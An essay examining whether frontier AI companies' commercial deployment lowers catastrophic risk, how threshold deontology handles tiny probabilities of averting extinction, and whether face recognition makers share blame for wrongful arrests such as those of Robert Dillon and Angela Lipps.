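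Anthropic's record on legislation is also mixed. It initially opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks, and moved to lukewarm support after amendments. Among other changes, it persuaded legislators to drop a proposed state body that would have advised on frontier models. The governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which took effect in 2026 and which Lansing calls far weaker. Supporters can say that the company helped enact the first law that could pass, and critics can say that it helped weaken a better one. Neither view establishes what California would have done without Anthropic.

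That missing comparison is the main weakness in the argument. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and other laboratories released similar models within months. OpenAI may have shown them that the method was worth the money, or they may have been about to get there anyway. If one company's demonstration can speed up everyone else's work, a careful company at the frontier adds to the danger each time it succeeds. But if laboratories would reach the same ideas at about the same time anyway, the careful company's absence would change little apart from the loss of its safety research. The evidence so far does not rule out either possibility.

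### The resignations of 2026 and Bengio's call

Several employees of the companies making this bet gave up on it in the second half of 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before and was about to join METR. Benton (2026) argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in October and called for laboratories to operate like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

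A few days later, Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) urged others to follow. He wrote that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough and sometimes gave way to the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that each company must win because its rivals would behave worse. He also had an interest in the matter, since he was recruiting for LawZero, which he wrote needed "people like you".

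Bengio spends most of his letter disputing the third premise, that the companies' work lowers the risk. He disputes the first in one sentence: "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." His case is stronger without that sentence, which, read literally, would forbid a project that added a tiny risk while removing a large one, and so perhaps LawZero's own attempt to build advanced AI.

OpenAI responded to Robinson that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, Digital Market Reports wrote in October. Senior staff at Anthropic confirmed much of what Coxon had said. Hubinger, who was still working there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In two essays that amount to the company's reply, Amodei argues that the danger is real, that progress should be slower, and that careful developers can still reduce the risk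 by taking part. More than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories had already asked in July for tools to slow down automated AI development.

Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger, but one left and the other stayed. Believing that the risk is high therefore doesn't settle whether a careful company raises or lowers it. The resignations do show that some of the people who understood the risks best concluded that the bet was failing. This weakens one form of the argument, that outsiders should trust a laboratory's judgement because its staff understand the risks so well.

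One piece of evidence favours the positioning argument. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, and attributes part of the surge to the chief executives' calls for a slowdown. Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then addressed the United Nations Security Council. They probably got that hearing because they run leading companies. Coxon's warning also carried weight because he had worked for their companies.

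### A margin for error

William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams before resigning, proposed in 2024 that people who have to act under this much uncertainty should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough. Ten times might be, if the person deciding was confident that their estimate wasn't off by a factor of ten. Saunders still accepts consequences as the standard, but he thinks that people in a race misjudge them because they are biased or misinformed, and that a strict rule would lead to better results than each person's best guess.

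In the discussion that followed, one critic objected that requiring a tenfold margin would stop honest companies, which would calculate their margin and fall short, but not reckless ones, which would not calculate it at all. The rule could also be very demanding. If a laboratory's work adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, it would have to remove ten points elsewhere. If the total risk is about 10%, near Hubinger's minimum, the laboratory would have to remove nearly all of it.

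The critic conceded that a rule might cripple careful companies and still be a good rule. Saunders gave up the tenfold figure for existential risk and suggested requiring something like 95% confidence that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for bias. This is a better test, because the most likely serious mistake about deployment is to misjudge whether it raises or lowers the danger. If selling models speeds up the race by more than the research makes it safer, the company is adding to the danger, and requiring a larger estimated benefit won't correct that. Another participant suggested relying less on a number and more on how many people without a conflict of interest had examined the decision and agreed with it.

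Neither version does much for the people in jail. The face recognition firm expects to save 8,000 lives and cause ten arrests. Even if each arrest were as bad as a death, the benefit would be 800 times the harm, far more than a tenfold margin requires. A margin protects people against a company's errors but gives none of them a right to refuse.

### What evidence would help

Some of what a company would need to show, or its critics would need to find, is fairly definite.

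| Claim | Evidence that deployment lowers the risk | Evidence that deployment raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue pays for safety research | Audited spending on catastrophic-risk research rises with sales | Extra revenue goes almost entirely into bigger models and faster training |
| Research needs frontier models | Employees make discoveries that outsiders with full access could not, and rivals use them | Safety methods mainly help the company release its next model sooner |
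| Rivals follow a careful company | Rivals copy a costly safeguard before any law requires it | Rivals' internal plans show them bringing training forward after its launches |
| A leading company improves the law | Binding limits on the company pass because it supported them | The company's lobbying removes outside oversight from bills |

The companies hold most of these records, including the budgets and the planning documents. Publishing them could show whether commercial deployment raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. It would not produce a figure like one in a million, since a catastrophe that ends humanity can happen only once and leaves no frequency to measure. A company that asks other people to bear a harm for the sake of a safety gain should have to show at least that deployment lowers the risk, and the companies have not yet done so.

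## The view that rights give way above a threshold, and what small probabilities do to it

*Threshold deontology* is the view that a constraint holds until enough is at stake, and then gives way. The legal philosopher Michael Moore called himself a threshold deontologist in an article about torture, and Alexander (2000) explains Moore's position in *Deontology at the Threshold*. On Moore's view, nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, even if that would have the better result. But killing or torturing the person becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if it would save enough people.

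On this view, whether the face recognition firm may keep selling depends on where the threshold is and how much a one-in-a-million chance counts towards it.

### Fixed sums and multiples

In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, Zamir and Medina propose writing such thresholds as mathematical functions. Let B be the number of lives an act saves and H the number it takes. B might have to exceed H by a fixed number, be at least some multiple of H, or both. The figures below are only illustrations.

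| Threshold | Rule | To justify killing 1, save more than | To justify killing 100, save more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | B > H + 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,100 |
| Multiple | B > 1,000 × H | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Both | B > 10 × H + 1,000 | 1,010 | 2,000 |

A fixed sum gives little protection against large harms. If the sum is 1,000 lives, someone who kills a million people needs to save only a little over 1,001,000, which is barely stricter than what consequentialism requires. A multiple is equally strict for harms of any size, but it sets no minimum benefit, so a modest benefit can justify a small enough harm. A rule that combines the two avoids both problems, but its defenders must justify two numbers instead of one.

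Most people seem to judge such trades by the ratio of people saved to people killed. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes experiments in which participants read about Harry, who can save a group from a terrorist attack only by a plan that kills bystanders. Most were confident that he should kill one to save 100, and that he should not kill 99 to save 100. They were about evenly split on killing one to save two, although that also saves just one life on balance. Their answers hardly changed when the choice was to kill 10 to save 20, or 100 to save 200. The researchers think this may be reasonable, since killing 100 to save 200 looks like making the one-for-two trade a hundred times.

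These participants put the threshold far lower than most philosophers do. Moore had "extraordinary harms" in mind, and Michael Walzer, writing about war, had in mind a "supreme emergency".

### Is the threshold arbitrary?

In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Moore (2018) sums up Alexander's main worry as the charge that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary". Deontologists seem to add them only to escape cases where their theory would let a city burn. If a right protects someone from being sacrificed for others, it is hard to see why that protection should end when 1,000 lives are at stake rather than 900 or 2,000.

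A threshold also has strange implications for cases close to it. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, and a rescuer can save 999 people only by killing one. He may not kill that person unless someone else is also in danger and would be saved, so he has a reason to put another person in danger.

Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* gives a similar example about policy. A government decides that no economic gain could justify risking x patients in intensive care, though some gain could justify risking x − 1. Its experts agree that avoiding a lockdown would lead to x − 1 patients at most, and it is about to decide against one. Then a maverick whom nobody trusts predicts x. The government must now lock down whatever the economic cost, because there is some small chance that he is right about the one extra patient. Making the threshold vague doesn't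 help much, according to Stefánsson. A vague threshold can lead the government to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, or leave it with no permissible choice.

The example works because the rule gives catastrophe infinite weight on one side of the threshold. A threshold deontologist can avoid this by giving the constraint a large but finite weight. At 999 lives the case for killing is then almost as strong as the case against, and at 1,001 it is slightly stronger. A mistake about which side of the threshold a case falls on would matter little. The exact number still looks arbitrary, but consequentialists have a similar problem, because they need to decide how many nights in jail are as bad as one death, and nobody has derived that number from first principles.

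Nelkin and her colleagues explain how a view that gives rights a finite weight differs from consequentialism that counts rights violations as very bad, though critics may equate the two. Someone who only wants fewer killings will kill one person to stop two murders, whereas a threshold deontologist who demands a thousandfold benefit will refuse. Making each killing count as worse doesn't remove this difference, because two killings are still worse than one.

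Deciding who may claim to have reached the threshold is a harder problem. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that if executions deter enough murders, the state is morally required to carry them out. Carol Steiker answered, in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*, that believers in thresholds need not accept this, even with good proof of deterrence. Part of her reason is that an execution is a purposeful killing by the state. The firm's arrests are neither purposeful nor deadly, but like executions they would recur every year as part of routine operations, and defenders of thresholds mostly had emergencies in mind.

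### The firm's figures against two thresholds

The firm's 8,000 expected lives come to 800 for each of the ten people wrongly jailed. Suppose wrongful jailing is a serious violation and the threshold is 1,000 lives per serious violation. The firm falls below the threshold and has to stop selling. If better software reduced the number of people wrongly jailed to seven, the figure would be about 1,140 lives per person and the firm could keep selling.

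The same threshold would require the firm to hire the trained examiners, although it should not do so on expected value alone. With them, the firm would save 80 fewer lives in expectation but prevent eight arrests. That is ten lives per arrest prevented, a hundredth of the threshold. The firm would then cause two arrests and save 7,920 lives in expectation, nearly 4,000 per arrest. A threshold can therefore matter a great deal even when it doesn't stop a company altogether, because it applies to each harm the company could have avoided.

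These sums treat 8,000 lives in expectation as if the firm would certainly save 8,000 people. Another kind of threshold could set a minimum probability, for example by allowing a serious violation only if it has at least a 1% chance of averting the disaster. The firm's chance is 10,000 times too small. The minimum has to apply to the chance that the violation averts the disaster. If it applied only to the chance of the disaster itself, anyone who accepted Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% could excuse a violation that lowered the risk by a trillionth.

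There is some evidence that people think this way about rescues. When Nelkin and colleagues asked about sacrificing four people, participants were generally in favour if it would certainly save five, and against if it offered a 1% chance of saving 500, though the expected number of lives saved is the same. For harms, however, they judged a 1% chance of killing 100 people much as they judged killing one for certain. The firm offers the combination they disliked, a nearly certain harm in exchange for a very unlikely rescue. The participants may be mistaken, but anyone who defends the firm by multiplying the number of lives by the probability of saving them has to explain why.

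### Future people

The multiplication gives a much larger result once it includes people who will be born only if humanity survives. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom cautiously estimated that there will be 10¹⁶ future lives if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century. A one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction is then worth 10 billion lives. If saving 1,000 lives justifies one violation, the firm could justify causing ten million wrongful arrests.

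*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate as 10²⁴ future people. With that estimate, the view would allow the firm to jail everyone alive about 125,000 times over. Raising the threshold to a million lives would still allow it to jail each person 125 times. Bostrom's larger estimate, which assumes that minds can run on computers throughout the reachable universe, is 10⁵⁴ years of life. Any finite threshold can be exceeded if the estimate is large enough.

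One response is to leave these people out of the count, because extinction would prevent them from existing, and someone who never exists has no complaint to weigh against the arrested man's. This restores the figure of 8,000, but it requires the controversial view that the loss of the whole human future adds nothing to the case for a violation.

Thorstad, a philosopher who accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully, disputes the size of the numbers. His *High risk, low reward* begins with a model from the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The expected value of the future is

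v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, close to the estimate of many people who worry about extinction, this comes to only four centuries' worth of life, because humanity might survive this century but would probably not survive many more. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, so even removing all of it adds no more than one century's worth of life.

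The firm claims to cut the risk by one in a million in absolute terms. In this model, that is worth one millionth of v/r, or five millionths of a century. If a century of human life counts as roughly eight billion lives, the cut is worth 40,000 lives, compared with 10 billion on Bostrom's cautious estimate. Thorstad's argument therefore removes the astronomical numbers but doesn't settle the firm's case, because the cut is still worth 4,000 lives per arrest, which is above the threshold of 1,000.

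The higher the risk in every century, the less a fixed reduction in this century's risk is worth, so the reduction is worth least on the estimates of the companies that give the strongest warnings. This holds even if the value of each century grows. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk per century is 20%, and 49,950 times when it is 0.2%.

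Pessimists can still get the huge numbers if the danger is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, which Thorstad calls the *time of perils* hypothesis. He thinks the evidence for it is weak. Someone who expects humanity to be nearly safe once it has survived the danger from AI is relying on this hypothesis, and needs an argument that the danger will fall that low.

### When nobody knows which way the risk moves

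So far the firm has been sure that it lowers the risk. Suppose instead that it sees a 55% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10,000, and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps because its success speeds up a race. The net effect is

0.55 × 1/10,000 − 0.45 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000.

That saves 80,000 lives in expectation, ten times the original claim. It works out to 8,000 lives per arrest, well above the threshold of 1,000. Yet there is nearly an even chance that the firm is jailing innocent people and also making extinction more likely.

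The result is very sensitive to the executives' confidence that they lower the risk. If they are 50.5% confident, the firm saves 8,000 lives in expectation and falls below the threshold. At 50.7%, it saves 11,200 and passes. Nobody can judge a company's effect on an arms race to a fifth of a percentage point. If such a judgement determines whether it is permissible to jail ten people, the constraint gives them very little protection. Requiring the 95% confidence that Saunders suggested would protect them much better.

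A threshold deontologist also has a reason to reject the subtraction, because it counts a death the firm causes the same as a death it prevents. A consequentialist would accept this, but a believer in constraints would not. If the deaths it causes count even a quarter more, the 45% chance of harm outweighs the 55% chance of helping, and the bet has a negative value. If they count a thousand times more, the firm would have to be nearly certain that it was helping for the bet to have a positive value.

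### Constraints and the chance of breaking them

Absolutists don't weigh anything against a constraint, but they still need to say what to do when an act only might violate one.

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith describe a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. He may or may not intend to kill them, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. If shooting an innocent man is always wrong, a rescuer needs to know how probable the skier's innocence must be for shooting him to be forbidden.

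Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers the three possible answers. If the rule forbids any action that might break it, it forbids practically everything. Courts, for instance, would have to close, because no verdict is certain. If the rule forbids only actions that are certain to break it, it permits practically everything, because violations are almost never certain. A cut-off between the two gives contradictory results. Suppose a rescuer may shoot if the chance of innocence is below 5%, and two skiers each have a 4% chance of being innocent. He may shoot either one, but he may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is nearly 8%.

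The firm could exploit a cut-off of this kind. Suppose police run a million searches a year with its software, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of leading to a wrongful arrest. Every search falls below a cut-off of one in 10,000, yet about ten people a year would be wrongly arrested. Adding up the risks of all the searches would put the firm over the cut-off, but Huemer shows that adding up every risk a person has imposed would be too strict. A juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need stronger proof in her next trial than a fellow juror who had not.

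Another suggestion is to limit the risk to each person separately. In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) answer Jackson and Smith by appealing to deontology's concern for individuals. On this view, a court system can be permissible even though it's certain to punish somebody innocent, because it puts no particular person at much risk. The firm would meet this standard too, since each resident's chance of wrongful arrest, about one in 33 million, is far below any plausible limit.

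That result should worry anyone who favors the suggestion, and a case from Huemer makes it look worse. Joe, a soldier in a just war, can end it either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million civilians. Each resident of the ten cities faces a 10% risk, so if the limit is 10% per person, Joe must spare the man and launch the missile. Spreading a risk over more people may make it fairer, but it doesn't reduce the number of people harmed.

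Judging acts one by one can also forbid too much. In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (Huemer 2009), Mary finds two prisoners, A and B, strapped to torture machines with two dials. The first dial raises A's pain and lowers B's by twice as much, and the second does the reverse. Turning either dial alone wrongs one prisoner, but turning both leaves both prisoners better off. It seems right to judge Mary's conduct as a whole. But the firm cannot use this defence, because the man it sends to jail gets almost nothing in return.

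### Multiply, reclassify or ignore

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute constraints. If certainly breaking a rule gives a reason of weight W against an act, then a probability p of breaking it gives a reason of weight p × W. Risks then add up properly without a cut-off. But small chances of enormous benefits can add up in the same way, as in the example where benefits to 10²⁴ future people justify jailing everyone.

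In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar thinks deontologists should build their own decision theory, and that they can keep more of the standard one than they suppose. The "utility" of an outcome need only measure how strongly an agent's reasons support it, so it can reflect who caused a harm and how, as well as the amount of harm. Lazar rejects the usual argument for maximising expected utility, that it brings the most good in the long run, because this argument justifies wronging people now by later results. He also wants deontologists to be sceptical when a few people bear serious burdens so that many others can each gain a little. The firm's trade fits this description if a one-in-a-million chance of survival counts as a small benefit to each person.

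Tenenbaum objects to multiplying probabilities at all. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), he argues that moral rules apply to intentional acts, and that risk changes which act someone performs. Suppose a driver could save time by crossing farmland where children often play out of sight. In Tenenbaum's view, he must not cross to sell his wheat, or even to bring food to famine victims if children are likely to be there. But in harvest season, when a strict rule keeps the children away, he should cross with the food. Tenenbaum accepts that the probabilities matter in these cases but denies that the driver has to multiply them by anything.

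On this view, the firm can choose only to fund research that might help, because it doesn't know that saving humanity is in its power. Its act therefore doesn't count as a rescue, even one discounted for uncertainty. The harm to the ten people is much less doubtful, since the firm sells its product knowing from past years that some buyers will use it to jail the innocent. The view fits what many people would say about the firm. It is less helpful when the chance of averting extinction is, say, 5%, because someone still has to decide how likely an attempt must be to succeed before it counts as a rescue.

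The simplest response to tiny probabilities is to ignore them, which philosophers call *Nicolausian discounting* after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714. Any chance below some cut-off counts as zero, however much is at stake. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends this against the objection that people who followed it would not wear seat belts. A 500-mile drive carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, but the essay recommends judging all of a person's drives together, which gives a lifetime risk of about one in 100.

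Pooling can also rescue the firm's claim. Suppose 10,000 firms each cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. Together they cut it by about 1%, which nobody would ignore. They also jail 100,000 people, so the ratio is still 800 lives per arrest. Pooling can take a claim past a probability cut-off or a fixed sum, but not past a threshold set as a multiple of the harm, because the benefit and the harm grow together. The essay cites conservative estimates that $1 billion spent on AI safety cuts the risk by around one in 100,000, and treats this as too much to ignore.

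Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, shows that ignoring small probabilities also makes the verdict depend on how someone describes the possibilities. Boris and Doris are commanders who must not kill civilians, and each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it. Doris's has a 0.2% chance of hitting a building with 99 people in it and a 0.2% chance of hitting one with 101. If both commanders ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3%, Boris may not fire but Doris may, because each of her two possible accidents falls below the cutoff.

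This problem is severe for the firm. If the cut-off is one in ten million, the safety gain is above it and counts in full. Each resident's one-in-33-million chance of wrongful arrest is below it and is ignored, even though someone will almost certainly go to jail.

Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, would judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, not how improbable. On this view, the firm could not dismiss the risk of a wrong match, however unlikely it is for any given person, because wrong matches are a normal way for face recognition to fail. That seems right about the arrests, but it is much harder to judge what is normal for an event like human extinction, which has never happened.

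### When a small shift could be enough

A small chance of preventing a disaster sometimes justifies infringing a right. Airport guards search millions of people, and almost every search has only a tiny chance of stopping a bomb. Many people accept the searches because the interference is slight, the whole programme may well prevent an attack, and nobody seriously thinks it makes bombings more common. Passengers also benefit from the security their own searches help provide.

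The firm does poorly by the same standards. Jail is a serious harm, the jailed men gain almost nothing, and the firm could prevent most of the arrests by giving up ten expected lives for each. A threshold low enough to excuse those avoidable arrests would give people hardly any protection. If the firm hired the examiners and had strong evidence that its research lowered the risk, the remaining two arrests would be a much closer case. People who accept multiplying the lives at stake by the probability of saving them could allow these arrests, at nearly 4,000 expected lives each, but people who require a real chance of averting the disaster could not.

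A lighter infringement may need less to justify it, but a laboratory can also infringe the rights of far more people. Suppose a laboratory copies the posts of 100 million people without consent, and the resulting research cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. In expectation, it saves one life for every 12,500 people whose posts it copied. Whether that justifies the copying depends on how serious each infringement is.

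Better evidence about AI could show whether a company lowers the risk and whether the danger is likely to pass, but not whether an expected life counts as much towards a threshold as a person someone actually saves. If expected lives count equally, slightly more confidence in a forecast can determine whether the company may let people go to jail. If they don't, the company needs a much larger effect on the risk, and being surer of a one-in-a-million gain would not help.

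## Wrongful arrests and discrimination: does the maker of the system violate anyone's rights?

The argument so far has assumed that the face recognition firm, and not only the police, wrongs the innocent people who go to jail. The firm could deny this on the grounds that its software produced names, and officers, prosecutors and a judge decided what to do with them. If that is a good defence, the constraint against jailing innocent people doesn't apply to the firm, and the firm needs no safety gain to excuse its sales.

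### How a search becomes an arrest

The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for a Florida man, Robert Dillon, describes how police use face recognition. An officer starts with a *probe image*, a picture of the unknown person, often taken from a surveillance camera. The software converts the face into a set of numbers called a template and compares it with the templates of stored photographs. It gives each comparison a similarity score and returns a list of the closest faces, sometimes dozens or even hundreds. At most one person on the list is the one the police want, and if that person isn't in the database, everyone on the list is the wrong person.

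A score of 93% measures how similar the templates of two photographs are, on a scale that differs between systems. It is not the chance that the photographs show the same person. That chance also depends on how many strangers are in the database and whether the right person is in it.

Florida's FACES system, for example, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose that one stranger's photograph in a million scores 93% or more, that the culprit's always does, and that the culprit is in the database half the time. Searches then return an average of 0.5 true matches and 38.5 false ones, so only about one high scorer in 78 is the culprit. If instead one stranger in 100 million scores that high, the officer would still see 93%, but the average number of false matches falls to 0.385 and more than half of the high scorers are the culprit.

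Police often try to confirm a match by showing a witness a line-up of the suspect's photograph and fillers, which are photographs of people they know to be innocent. In a six-photo line-up, a witness who guesses will pick an innocent suspect one time in six. But the software has selected someone who looks like the culprit, while officers choose fillers who look like the suspect. An innocent suspect is therefore likely to be the closest match to the witness's memory. If she would pick him whether or not he was guilty, her choice adds no evidence. In a brief for Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested after a false match, the ACLU (2024) made a similar argument and called such identifications "inherently suggestive".

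### Three arrests

On 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, twice asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next day an officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The man's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran images from the case through a face recognition program and reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features".

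Dillon's lawyers allege that the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, then ignored almost all the evidence that Dillon was innocent. Dillon told O'Connell by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer. Licence-plate readers did not record Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days either side. The manager, who had been busy working that night, picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was completely sure, but nobody showed the photographs to the girl.

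After six months without further investigation, O'Connell applied for a warrant. He cited the 93% match and the line-up but left out the phone call, the plate search and the distance. A judge signed the warrant, and in August 2024 a deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife. Dillon spent the night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges nearly two months later. Dillon is suing the city, O'Connell, the sergeant and the sheriff, but not the company that made the software.

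Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent far longer in jail, about five and a half months. Police arrested her in July 2025 on a bank fraud warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. According to Particle.news' *Wrongful Arrest After AI Match Prompts Fargo Police Policy Shift*, the lead came from police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had used Clearview AI, a face search engine built on photographs from the internet. Lipps was held without bail in a Tennessee jail for 108 days before her extradition in late October. Prosecutors dropped the case on 24 December, after records showed that she had been in Tennessee.

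*Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that Fargo's police chief later admitted errors and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps. In September, Lipps sued the city and a detective for $10 million. Fargo has since asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, according to *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (Electric 94.9, 2026).

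A court has already refused such a request in a third suit. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a breach of clearly established law. An official who has not committed such a breach has *qualified immunity* and doesn't have to pay damages.

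In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit or grant Kilmer immunity at this stage. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he ruled the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have got his warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The ruling doesn't find Kilmer liable, but it treats an officer as answerable for the arrest regardless of the software's output.

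### How many cases, and who is at risk

In July 2026 the ACLU counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests from false matches in the United States. It did not name Osorio among them, so the total is probably at least 16. The real number could be much higher, because cases can take years to come to light. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, at Maryland's request in June 2021, and the public did not learn of it until April 2026. Officers may also conceal the search, and a defendant who never learns about it can't challenge it. In a murder case, Cleveland police hid their use of face recognition from the judge who issued a search warrant, according to ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology*. The known cases reveal little about how often searches go wrong, since nobody has a national count of searches.

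Tests give better estimates of error rates. In 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory published tests of the software that British police use to search custody photographs. The laboratory measured how often the software returned a false match when the person was not in the database. At one setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%, almost 250 times the rate for white people.

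Makers can reduce this gap. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. But some highly accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable gap. These results are old for such a fast-moving technology, but they show that large differences between groups were avoidable even then.

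Unequal errors also weaken the hypothetical firm's offer to lower every resident's risk of death by 33 times as much as it raises their risk of jail. If a Black woman's risk of wrongful arrest is ten times the average, her ratio is only about three to one. She might still accept, but she is getting a much worse deal than her neighbours because the software is more likely to misidentify her.

### Suits against the makers

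Most of these plaintiffs have sued only the police. The constitutional right against unreasonable seizure applies to the government, and the federal statute that lets people sue over it seldom covers a company that only sold the government a product. A plaintiff also may not know whose algorithm the police used. So the lack of suits against makers is weak evidence that makers do nothing wrong.

In 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks after a false face recognition match. He spent ten days in jail, although he had been miles from the crime. He sued both the police and Idemia, a French maker of face recognition systems.

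Christopher Gatlin's more recent case is against Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. A St. Louis detective uploaded a still from a blurry video of an assault to facial recognition software, though a hood and surgical mask partly covered the attacker's face. MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer report that the software returned several names and that the detective built a case against Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent ties to the scene. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail according to Kansas City Defender's *St. Louis Police Authoritarian AI Program Leads to Innocent Black Man Caged*, or about two years according to ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026).

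Gatlin's amended complaint brings product liability claims over Amazon's Rekognition. Amazon answers that its terms of service prohibit police from using Rekognition for criminal investigations. Police arrested him in August 2021, more than a year after Amazon announced its moratorium on police use.

If Amazon didn't know that the police were using Rekognition and had no practical way to find out, the ban is a serious defence. But the ban also shows that Amazon foresaw this kind of use. If a company forbids something in its terms, learns that a customer is doing it anyway and keeps supplying the service, it can't put all the blame on the customer.

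In a product liability case, the maker is responsible for its own product, so Gatlin's claims don't require proof that Amazon arrested him or even that it helped the police do something wrong. If a car's brakes fail, the carmaker can be liable to an injured pedestrian even though someone else was driving.

### Does the officer's choice clear the maker?

Makers can appeal to an old principle. In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that someone whose act precedes a harm normally hasn't caused it if another person then makes a free, deliberate and informed choice to do it. For example, a shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife does not cause a stabbing that the buyer later chooses to commit.

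The arrests seem to fit this principle, because police rules already warned officers against relying on a match. In Jacksonville Beach, officers were supposed to treat results as "strictly investigative leads". Florence had a similar policy, and under a model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, a search result does not establish probable cause for an arrest. Clearview puts a disclaimer about reliability on its results. If the allegations against O'Connell are true, he also chose to withhold evidence of Dillon's innocence from a judge.

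The principle helps the maker less when the officer's choice is uninformed. An officer who reads "93% match" as near certainty has misunderstood the evidence, and the maker may have contributed to that. The sergeant chose the word "match" in Dillon's case, but the maker usually decides whether scores look like percentages. A maker could hide the number, reject blurred images or show officers other faces that scored almost as high. People tend to trust a precise figure from a machine over their own judgement (*automation bias*), so a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen may not be enough.

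Criminal law has a similar rule for extreme cases. If a poisoner has an unsuspecting courier deliver a cake that kills someone, the poisoner is guilty of murder and the courier has done nothing wrong. The comparison is imperfect because face recognition companies don't want innocent people in jail, but it shows that another person's part in a harm doesn't always reduce the responsibility of whoever started it. The maker of a system has more to explain when the officer using it understood less.

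The maker and the police often share control over the settings. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) points out that a lower threshold brings officers more alerts but also more mistaken identifications. In Britain the police chose the threshold. According to the Guardian, they raised it to reduce the bias, then lowered it when forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The officers who lowered it knew about the bias and accepted it, so they bear much of the blame for the errors that followed, but the maker still built software that made far more mistakes with some faces than with others.

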